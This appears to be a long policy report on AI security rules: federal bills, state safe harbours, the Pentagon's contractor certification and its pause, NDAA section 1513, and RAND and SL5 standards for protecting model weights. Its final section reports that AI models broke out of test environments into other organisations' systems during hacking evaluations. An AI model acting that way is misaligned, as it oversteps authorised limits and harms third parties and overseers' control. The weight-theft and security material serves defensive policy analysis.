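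The predecessors, S. 3205 and H.R. 6936, would have required more of suppliers. OMB would have told agencies to adopt the framework, with guidance due within 180 days, and suppliers would have had to attest that they followed it to be eligible for AI contracts. Suppliers would also have had to give agencies enough access to data, models and parameters for testing. Supporters of the bills included Microsoft, Okta, Workday and Hugging Face.

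The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, gave those bills a mostly favourable review in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024). It thought they could improve security and make standards more uniform across agencies, but warned that small vendors without the resources to comply might be unable to compete with larger ones. The bills would have required suppliers to take actions "consistent with the framework", but didn't specify those actions or any means of enforcement.

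The two problems make each other worse. A large company that doesn't know what will satisfy an agency can do more than necessary and hire a lawyer to explain it. The claims firm has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it could lose the contract or be left with a false attestation. H.R. 8819 drops the attestation and would replace the unspecified actions with stated minimums, which answers part of R Street's concern. The minimums could still be too expensive for a small firm. The bill has no separate level for small contractors and doesn't require NIST to estimate their compliance costs.

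R Street also objected to the exemption for national security systems, because those systems hold some of the most sensitive information. It suggested requiring agencies to check them internally against the framework and similar guidance. H.R. 8819 keeps the exemption and does not require such checks. It would have NIST look at national security policies on AI for ideas that other agencies could use.

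### Safe harbours in state law

States have used the frameworks differently, as a partial protection for companies that the state or an injured person takes to court.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a few practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties for a violation that can't be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000.

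A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Discovery through feedback or adversarial testing also counts, without reference to NIST, so a company that tests its models seriously may never need to prove that it followed the profile. Substantial compliance would be hard to prove, because NIST presents the profile's 200-odd actions as suggestions and it is unclear how many a company would have to take. The statute also cites the profile by its full title, which the 2026 renaming could make outdated. H.R. 8819 avoids this problem by adding "or any successor document" to its definition of the framework.

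Colorado's 2024 AI act set a stricter condition. It targeted discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on insurance. A developer had a defence if it could prove that it had found a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, corrected it, *and* otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI framework or an equivalent. One permitted alternative was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its advantage is that an outside auditor can certify a company against it, while NIST offers no certification under its own framework. Legislators postponed the act's effective date from February 2026 to the end of June, and the act was still in dispute when the year began, so a firm should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 defence.

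These provisions offer little protection to a developer whose weights are stolen, because both acts concern what an AI system does to people. The older state laws on data breaches are more useful for security. Ohio's 2018 law gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a breach if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework. The law takes account of a company's size and resources, and gives it a year to catch up when the framework changes. It covers breaches of personal or restricted information, so it could help the claims firm if the stolen weights contained claimants' details, but it might not if the breach exposed only the weights of a closed model. The defence also doesn't change the firm's contractual promises to insurers.

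Texas did something similar for small businesses in 2025. A company with fewer than 250 employees that maintained a suitable security programme can still owe compensation after a breach, but it does not have to pay exemplary damages, which are intended to punish. The programme required for this protection depends on the company's size. Companies with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training. For those with 20 to 99 employees, the requirements include the 56 safeguards in the basic group of the CIS Controls, a list published by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. Companies with 100 to 249 employees have to meet one of the full frameworks.

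The forty-person claims firm therefore gets a list it can work through. The CIS safeguards are general security measures, such as keeping an inventory of devices and requiring a second login factor, so they don't cover poisoned data or models. Still, the Texas law shows that a safe harbour can refer to broad frameworks and also give small firms specific requirements.

### Flexibility and its price

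People who defend outcome frameworks usually start by pointing out that companies differ. NIST intends the AI framework to be flexible enough for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes the Cyber AI Profile's outcomes as suited to both new and mature security programmes. A company that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework can add AI to its existing records.

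The saving from flexibility is real but easy to exaggerate. If the claims firm spent half a day on each outcome (an invented figure), deciding what it meant and writing down the answer, the AI framework would take 36 working days and the Cybersecurity Framework another 53, though some outcomes overlap. The firm would not yet have bought or changed anything. A list of required safeguards would spare it much of this thinking but might make it pay for things it doesn't need. Flexibility saves the most for companies with an unusual product or experienced security staff, while a small firm with an ordinary product may be better off with instructions.

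The argument from technical change is stronger. NIST published the AI framework two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies were building agents, but MEASURE 2.7 applies as written to prompt injection against an agent. By contrast, NIST has replaced its 2023 list of attacks and is drafting another replacement. A statute that listed the attacks known in early 2023 would have missed much of what worries the claims firm today.

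Company executives have praised the framework for leaving the details to them. *NIST's AI standards eyed as inspiration for federal regulation* (Gross, 2025) reports that Bhavin Shah, head of the AI company Moveworks, told Congress that NIST's AI standards were "actually pretty good" and that his company followed many of the recommendations. Anthony Habayeb, whose company Monitaur sells software for governing AI, argued that developers have business reasons to follow such guidance, because skipping tests or data checks produces a worse system. This argument holds for failures that customers notice, but it is less convincing for stolen personal data, which mostly hurts other people, or for a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

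Shah's remark also shows why voluntary use is weak evidence for a mandate. A company that follows only the recommendations it finds useful will naturally think well of them. Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst at Wolters Kluwer, told Gross that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations". A law requiring the framework would remove some of its appeal, and companies that had treated its outcomes as advice would start reading them with legal liability in mind.

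They would probably also produce more documents. Many outcomes in the AI framework call for documentation, and documents are the easiest thing to show an assessor. The claims firm could buy a set of AI policies, put its own name on them and cover most of the "govern" function within a week, even if all its engineers still had copies of the weights. An assessor could catch this by asking for access logs, but no outcome calls for that check.

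A careful firm, by contrast, may do good work and learn only in court, after a breach, whether its programme "reasonably conformed". Supporters of safe harbours can fairly answer that ordinary negligence law is no clearer, since it requires reasonable care without specifying any document to follow. A framework at least gives the judge and the firm the same text to argue from. But a safe harbour is meant to persuade companies to spend money on security before anything goes wrong, and a firm will spend less on a protection it can't be sure of getting.

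The dispute depends largely on the consequences of getting the answer wrong. If the claims firm uses the frameworks to plan its own work, vague outcomes do little harm and may prompt someone to ask a useful question. If a contract or a legal defence depends on them, the firm needs to know at least the minimum. Legislators could define that minimum as a few safeguards that a small developer can show it has, and keep the outcomes for everything above it, where companies differ most. For model weights, the safeguards might be a list of everyone with access, a second login factor, a hash of each version and a log of downloads. The claims firm could probably set these up in a few weeks, and an assessor could check them in a day.

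## The Pentagon's contractor certification and its extension to AI

Civilian agencies accepted a signed attestation from the supplier, but the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, designed a stricter system. An outside assessor would have to confirm that a company met 110 security requirements written by NIST before the company could win certain contracts. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to extend this system to its AI suppliers. Less than seven months later, the department suspended the outside assessments, mainly because of their expected effect on small firms.

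### A NIST list in defence contracts

The 110 requirements come from SP 800-171, which NIST wrote for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own computers. CUI is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or policy requires people to protect, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Most of the requirements are familiar ones about accounts, second login factors, activity logs and encryption. A clause in defence contracts has applied them to companies with CUI since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Companies had until the end of 2017 to comply. Another clause, used across the government, has 15 simpler requirements for "federal contract information", a wider category of non-public material that a company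 receives or produces under a contract.

Suppose the claims firm sorted medical claims for the military's health programme. The claims files would probably count as CUI, so the 110 requirements would apply to every system that stored or processed them, including the cloud account where the firm fine-tunes its model.

For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they complied. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that they did not comply consistently. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Ten companies are too few to estimate a violation rate for the roughly 200,000 that supply the department, but ten violations out of ten would be unlikely if most suppliers complied.

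The main legal risk for a company that misreported its security was the False Claims Act. MORSE Corp settled one such case for $4.6 million, and Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled another for $875,000. The security company Hive Systems notes in *Update on the CMMC Pause* that a company was liable for a false certification whether or not there had been a breach. But the government often learns of these cases from insiders, so the threat is weaker at a company where nobody notices the misreporting or wants to report it.

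### Three levels of proof

In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors by 1 February of that year (Department of Defense, 2024). The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For most companies, CMMC added a requirement to prove compliance but no new safeguards, since the sets of 15 and 110 requirements already applied to them.

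| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 from SP 800-171 | The company or, if the CUI is defence-related, an outside assessor; every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 against advanced attackers | A government team, every three years |

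At Levels 2 and 3 the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies. The outside assessors at Level 2 work for private firms that the contractor hires. A private body, the Cyber AB, authorises these firms, and each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment by a government team. The assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected safeguards. A contractor that misses a few of the less important requirements can receive a conditional certificate and has 180 days to meet them.

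A programme manager decides how sensitive the contract's information is, and a contracting officer puts the matching CMMC level into the call for bids, so the company doesn't choose its level. One official's mistake can therefore impose a large, unnecessary cost on the company or leave sensitive files without an outside check. According to GAO, 267 members of the department's acquisition workforce had finished the introductory CMMC course by September 2025. The programme office hoped that about 113,000 would take it within a year.

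The first version drew complaints about cost and complexity, so the department simplified it in November 2021 and then went through two rounds of rulemaking. In September 2025, the Department of Defense (2025) published the rule that put CMMC into contracts. The rule took effect on 10 November, nearly six years after the date Congress had set for the framework. The department planned four yearly phases, with self-assessment first, outside assessment from November 2026, government assessment at Level 3 from November 2027, and full coverage a year after that.

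### What certification costs

The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. CSIS reports an official figure of about $102,000 for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2. Roughly $31,000 would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover the company's preparation, documents and staff time. If the claims firm spread the cost over the certificate's three years, it would pay about $34,000 a year.

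These figures exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. The department assumed that contractors had already paid for that, because they had agreed to the requirements years earlier. Critics object that many hadn't, and that a company with a deficient network might have to buy encryption and login tools, separate its CUI from everything else, hire security staff, and pay for licences and monitoring every year. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that the total can reach about $594,000. For the forty-person claims firm, that would be nearly $15,000 per employee.

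The department's figure is a defensible estimate of what CMMC adds, because companies were already required to have the security that it assesses. But it is a poor estimate of what a company must spend to pass, and the inspector general's findings suggest that many companies would have had to pay for the security and the assessment at the same time.

The estimates of the total cost show the same confusion. In DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the later phases would cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. Davies also said more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments. If each paid the top of the department's range once every three years, they would pay about $3.9 billion a year in total, so the $7 billion probably includes substantial implementation costs.

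The Pentagon asked for comments in July 2026. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing Federal News Network, reports that internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation, and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned assessment fees.

Taxpayers bear part of the cost of certification. Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) quotes Pentagon official Stacy Bostjanick warning that contractors would pass on the expense and programme costs would rise. Some contractors can pass it on more easily than others. A company with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge allowable security costs to the government, while one with a fixed-price contract has to estimate them when it bids. A company seeking its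 first defence contract may have to pay for everything before it can compete. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), Callye Keen, who runs a small manufacturer in Virginia, described the choice as one between paying for compliance and paying for a new machine, a robot or another engineer.

Some of this spending doesn't protect any sensitive information. Large contractors have required Level 2 from subcontractors that hold no CUI, in case they later share some with them. Government offices also mark CUI inconsistently, as the department's staff have acknowledged, so companies protect more files than they need to. More consistent marking would reduce the number of computers and employees that an assessment covers without weakening protection for sensitive information.

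### Too few assessors

In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms, with 633 certified assessors between them. Davies compared the 100,000 companies with "around 100 assessors", but that figure is the number of firms. For 633 people to assess 100,000 companies on a three-year cycle, each would have to complete about one assessment every week of the year, working alone. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands of assessors.

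GAO warned in March 2026 that the Defense Department had not planned for a shortage of assessors or for small companies leaving the market, partly because officials considered these problems outside their control. Officials expected to deal with shortages by waiving the assessment requirement. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies were secure.

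Outside certification is hard to set up quickly because people won't train as assessors until they expect customers, and companies put off hiring assessors until a deadline is close. A government can ease this problem by starting with a small group of companies and adding more as the number of assessors grows. The department phased in CMMC, but the second phase was still far too large for the number of assessors available.

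Surveys give some indication of readiness, though security vendors ran all of those below and probably reached companies that were already interested. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August 2026 surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. As the title suggests, more contractors felt ready than could show it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* covers a Redspin survey conducted after the pause. Most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, and security spending had largely stayed the same.

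### The pause

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that Davies's memorandum called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current solicitations and, at the next suitable point, from existing contracts.

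The 110 requirements remain in force, companies still assess themselves, and the government can inspect any company. The pause therefore saves companies only the cost of an outside assessment, which is smaller than the cost of security itself. Companies might also stop spending on security if they conclude that nobody will check, but that would be risky. The lawyers Ramish and Prince argue that the pause may increase the danger of false-claims cases, and a company that has only its own assessment to rely on is easily tempted to rate itself too highly.

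Davies told a conference that the department had received over 1,100 responses by the August deadline, and that more than half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Many of the respondents would have had to pay for assessments, so their support is unsurprising. Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment captures a single moment, while attackers keep changing. This is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, but it applies equally to the remaining requirement, a self-assessment every three years. Continuous monitoring would also cost small companies money.

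The Cyber AB, whose existence depends on the programme, defended outside assessment, telling the department that a private market of assessors is "the converse of bureaucracy". It also supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that several government bodies have assessed, called independent audits a "fundamental necessity" for making sure that contractors do what they have agreed to. MITRE's view deserves more weight because audits cost it money and bring it no income.

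*RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes the short- and medium-term steps that a department task force had outlined by late October. The options Hive Systems lists are clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and perhaps a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had approved none of them. In December, a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking when it imposed the pause (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

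A narrower restart of CMMC looks like the best option. The case for outside checks is still strong, because the inspector general found failures in self-assessment at every check, and a stolen weapon design does the same damage whatever the size of the company that loses it. CMMC failed mainly because of its scale. Outside assessors could assess the contractors that handle the most sensitive information, and government inspectors could visit a random sample of the rest. Random visits would give every company a reason to be truthful, at no cost to most of them in a given year.

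### What section 1513 adds for AI

Congress had already ordered the extension to AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, and then to require contractors to follow it.

| Provision | What the department must do | What it could mean for a supplier |
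|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Address insiders, training, supply chains, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reports | New duties on data and models that SP 800-171 doesn't contain |
| Proportionality | Match security to the harm if someone stole or altered the system | Light duties for the claims firm, heavy ones for the developer of a model that can attack networks |
| Existing frameworks | Use documents such as NIST's 800 series and build on CMMC, as far as feasible | Evidence for the 110 requirements should count again |
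| Capable attackers | Put the most capable AI systems first, with top-level protection close to that of national security systems | Possibly isolated computers and vetted staff |
| Contract rules | Amend the defence procurement rules or do something similar | A supplier that refuses can't win the work |
| Tailoring | Fit requirements to the technology and to each company's task, as far as practicable | A company that only hosts a model needn't answer for its training data |
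| Planning | Consult industry and academia; set milestones, funding and measures of success | A chance to comment before the duties arrive |

Extending the certification to AI substantially changes what it protects. CMMC protects the government's information. The definition of CUI excludes information that a company holds in its own systems and neither received from an agency nor produced for one. This normally excludes the weights of a commercial model, so a developer could hold a Level 3 certificate and still let every engineer copy its best model. Section 1513 instead protects the supplier's own property, including any AI system that the department acquires and the source code, weights, training data, algorithms and evaluation software behind it.

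SP 800-171 would also need additions. NIST wrote it to keep information confidential, but much of AI security concerns integrity, meaning whether someone has poisoned the claims files or altered the weights. The department could draw on NIST's AI profile, SP 800-218A, but it would have to turn its optional tasks into requirements that CMMC assessors can mark as met or not met. Alternatively, it could wait for NIST's planned overlay for AI developers.

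Certification every three years is awkward for AI too. At one new version every three weeks, the claims firm would release about 52 versions before its next assessment, so an assessor would have to certify the firm's process rather than each model. Certifying the process would still require assessors who understand training pipelines. GAO heard that updating CMMC training and exam materials for a new edition of SP 800-171 could take up to a year. NIST issued revision 3 in May 2024, and CMMC still uses revision 2.

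The provision on capable attackers is the most demanding. National security systems are the computers that handle intelligence, command of forces and classified information, and their rules are much stricter than SP 800-171. Congress did not say which of those rules an AI developer should match, so the provision could require anything from stronger monitoring to a separate facility. Researchers have proposed more exact security levels for model weights. The same defence act tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The department must, as far as feasible, design the extra requirements for all its software, with AI-specific parts where necessary. That should prevent incompatible rules for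 AI and other software, though it may delay both.

### Who is covered

A "covered entity" is any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the department. Small companies are not exempt. The claims firm would be covered if it sold its service to the military health programme, and so would a large developer that sold the department access to a closed model. It is less clear whether the department "acquires" a system when it only pays for access, but excluding rented models would leave out many of the most capable ones, which Congress told the department to prioritise.

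The developer of the claims firm's open-weight model would not be covered, because it has no agreement with the department, but the model's weights are still a component of the firm's system. Taken literally, the definition would require the firm to guard a file that anyone can download. The proportionality rule avoids this, since nobody gains by stealing a public file. Tampering is still a risk, so the firm would have to check the file and protect its own tuned version.

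The definition doesn't mention subcontractors either. If the claims firm rents servers from a cloud company, the cloud company's agreement is with the firm, not the Pentagon. Defence contracts usually solve this by requiring suppliers to pass their duties on to subcontractors, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts that the AI requirements will reach deep into the supply chain, whatever a company's size. If large contractors pass on the strictest level as a precaution, as they did with CMMC, their subcontractors won't benefit from the tailoring that Congress ordered.

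Section 1532 of the same act also bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. Freshfields expects that even subcontractors will have to certify that they comply. A firm that built its service on a Chinese open-weight model might therefore have to replace the model and repeat its fine-tuning and tests, regardless of its security practices.

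### What the department owed in 2026

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It requires only a progress update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, a deadline that Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) puts at 16 June 2026. The law firm also points to CMMC's slow start. If the AI rules took as long as CMMC to reach contracts, they would arrive around the end of 2031.

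The neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), covers the department's own AI security and sets firmer dates. It required a department-wide policy within the same 180 days. The policy had to address specific attacks, including prompt injection, tampered models, model extraction and malicious code in model files, and set standards for testing and auditing. The provision also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to assess current practice, identify gaps, examine the department's use of unauthorised AI and of models from foreign countries of concern, and compare the department's policies with industry frameworks. In early August, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come.

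The June update and the August report both go to Congress, and neither section requires the department to publish them. Suppliers could therefore learn nothing from them even if the department met every deadline. Publishing at least the gaps would help companies such as the claims firm decide what to build now, because starting a log or a register of datasets early is much cheaper than reconstructing one later.

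The pause complicates the plan to build AI rules on CMMC. Freshfields judged in January that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC, but in July officials declined to rule out cancelling it. Congress told the department to build on CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible", so if the department cancelled the program, it would still have to write an AI framework, but without CMMC's existing levels, assessors and contract clauses. If the department keeps only self-assessment, the AI rules will start with the method of checking that CMMC was supposed to replace.

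### Does the cost clause constrain anything?

Section 1513 requires the Secretary to consider the costs and benefits of the contract rules he writes. As far as feasible, he must also design the rules so that the department can compare competing requirements openly, which the act calls "trade space analysis". And he must weigh slower AI development and deployment against the gain in security.

The clause sets no test that a rule could fail. Congress did not cap costs, require benefits to exceed them or ask for a published estimate. The only costs it included were those to the department and to the country's security and technological leadership. A supplier's compliance cost matters only if it affects one of these, for example through higher prices or fewer bidders. If the rules drove the claims firm out of defence work and a bigger company did the same job for the same price, the department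 could record no cost.

The cost clause's place in the act weakens it further. The clause applies to the contract rules, but the duty to give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems is part of the framework, which has no cost clause. On this reading, the Secretary could use cost to decide how many systems belong at the top level, how developers may meet its requirements and how soon, but not as a reason to have no top level.

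A court might strike down a rule if the department had ignored costs altogether, because agencies have to consider what Congress tells them to consider. A few pages of reasoning about costs would probably prevent that, particularly as judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The department's handling of CMMC also suggests that a cost analysis alone wouldn't stop the department from going ahead. It published estimates of more than $100,000 per assessment and continued with the program. It stopped under political pressure, after small firms had complained to the SBA and to members of Congress, who, Davies said, raised CMMC in every meeting.

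The requirement for an open comparison could still be useful. To compare requirements, the department needs to know what each one costs and how much risk it removes. It did not know this for SP 800-171, and in July 2026, ten years after those requirements entered defence contracts, it was asking companies which of them meaningfully reduced risk. For AI, it could collect these figures before making anything mandatory. Checking the hash of a model file costs the claims firm almost nothing, while an isolated training network might cost more than the firm's contract is worth. A single estimate for the whole framework would hide that difference. Congress wanted the comparison made "in a transparent manner" but did not say who should be able to see it.

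## Protecting weights and test environments at frontier developers

Congress told the Pentagon to protect its suppliers' most capable AI systems almost as strictly as national security systems, but did not say which protections developers should build. The most detailed answers come from outside government, starting with a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute with long ties to the Defense Department. They are meant for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, whose weights would be valuable to a thief. The claims firm doesn't need this protection because anyone can download its base model.

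### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as using a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Others include bribing an employee, breaking into a data centre and tampering with hardware before delivery. Nevo and colleagues also estimated which attackers could carry out each one. For example, a criminal gang can buy a stolen password, but hardly anyone except an intelligence service can intercept a shipment of chips.

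They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the attacker it should stop. The table gives the levels in simplified form.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, at most | What the developer needs, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic precautions such as patches and good passwords |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | The security of a well-run technology company |
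| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Weights that stay encrypted while in use, and several independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, special hardware and buildings like those for state secrets |

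Defining levels by attacker helps with tiering, because the requirements then depend on who would want the weights and how badly. A small company with a very dangerous model would belong in a higher tier than a huge company with an ordinary one. The levels are harder to use in an audit. A developer can test SL3 fairly directly by paying ten good hackers to attack it for a few months, but nobody can commission a billion-dollar attack to test SL5. For SL5, an assessor can only check that the right safeguards are in place, so someone has to specify them in writing.

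The assumptions about attackers' resources may also be out of date, because Nevo and colleagues counted human staff and AI agents can now do some of the same work. In 2026 OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software by themselves, so a criminal group with such a model might attempt what only a state could do in 2024. A standard that cites the levels would need to update these assumptions every year or two.

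The techniques and know-how behind a model are also worth stealing. They can be harder to protect than a file of weights because an employee can give away an important training technique in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to this knowledge, with 44 attack routes and five cumulative levels. RAND calls this framework descriptive, so it can help a developer choose a level but doesn't prescribe one.

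### The top level as a specification

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, has begun turning the highest level, SL5, into requirements. It published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse every requirement.

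The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and because an overlay shows only what is new. They also fill in many of the blanks in NIST's own outline for AI. For example, control PE-3(8) calls for double-door entrances at locations the organisation specifies, and the draft requires them at every entry to and exit from the protected area. Control IA-3 requires certain devices to identify themselves before they connect, and the draft applies this to every AI chip with access to the weights.

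Under this design, a developer trains and uses its protected models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" contain the few systems that handle the weights directly. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and engineers may not write and run code interactively. AI models can run their own research experiments on the wider network, in confined machines with few privileges. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets, with radio shielding, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Two authorised people must always be present.

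The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave an enclave. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the limit is 100 kilobytes (10⁵ bytes) a second. A thief who had defeated every other defence would still need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to copy the weights. At about four bytes per token, the same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, so researchers could still use the model.

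This limit causes problems for developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites exchange updates that can be about as large as the model. Under the draft, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make multi-site training infeasible and ask for other ideas. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state.

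No one can fully meet some of the other requirements today. The draft would require developers to screen all outside data for poisoning and other hostile content, but the best available methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. Developers would have to keep new data in a separate staging area until it passed the screening, and pay for research into better methods. Current commercial AI chips also lack some necessary protections. Private companies may not be able to vet employees thoroughly enough either, because they don't have the government's powers to investigate people.

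The draft is weakest on who checks compliance. Under the government rules for secure rooms, an official accredits the room, but under the draft the developer's own chief security officer or site manager does it. Self-accreditation could be a sensible start while no outside assessor exists for SL5, but as a legal requirement it would repeat the main weakness of the federal software attestation. The Defense Department would probably have to supply its own assessors if it adopted something similar under section 1513.

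### What developers have reached and what it cost

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it has reached SL5, and the task force's target dates suggest that none has. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced security measures for its most capable model. They were aimed mainly at non-state attackers, which is close to SL3. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights says the measures at its lower levels resemble practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but no public audit confirms this.

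In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter control over access to weights, more isolated test environments and more monitoring. Neither account names a RAND level or gives the number of people who can copy the weights. That number would be more useful to a buyer or regulator than a page describing hardening measures.

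Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a developer. The dollar figures in RAND's framework are the attackers' budgets. The Defense Department could give a price for an outside assessment of 110 ordinary requirements, but no comparable figure exists for an isolated training network. Developers must know roughly what they spend, so a regulator could ask them.

Frontier developers have given partial accounts of how security work affects their staffing and research speed. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on this (both figures are invented), the work would have cost about $19 million. That excludes the researchers who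 also helped and the product delays, which may well have cost more than the engineers' salaries.

After the incidents described below, both companies also slowed their research. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and earning rewards, for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. The companies used these delays to work on the models' behaviour as well as on security, so the delays overstate what a weight-security standard alone would cost. They also exclude the cost of proving compliance to an outsider.

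### Weight security in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to cover the security of frontier model weights. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

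The law requires a developer to follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. It doesn't name NIST or RAND, set a minimum level of security or require any particular standard. A company that promised SL3 in its framework could therefore be fined for falling short, while one that promised "industry-leading protections" would be much harder to penalize. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, and an accepted standard would let the state ask for more definite ones.

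New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its duties on weights and standards closely follow California's. The version the legislature first passed was stricter because it called for reasonable protections to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. A court could have judged developers against that requirement, but it would have had to decide what "reasonable" meant without a technical standard. The European code for general-purpose models calls for developers to set their own security goal, specifying which attackers they intend to stop.

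### Models that left their test environments

All of these rules assume that the danger comes from an attacker who wants the model. But in 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. In such tests, a model must retrieve hidden information from a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI ran them without their usual safeguards against hacking to find out the most a model could do.

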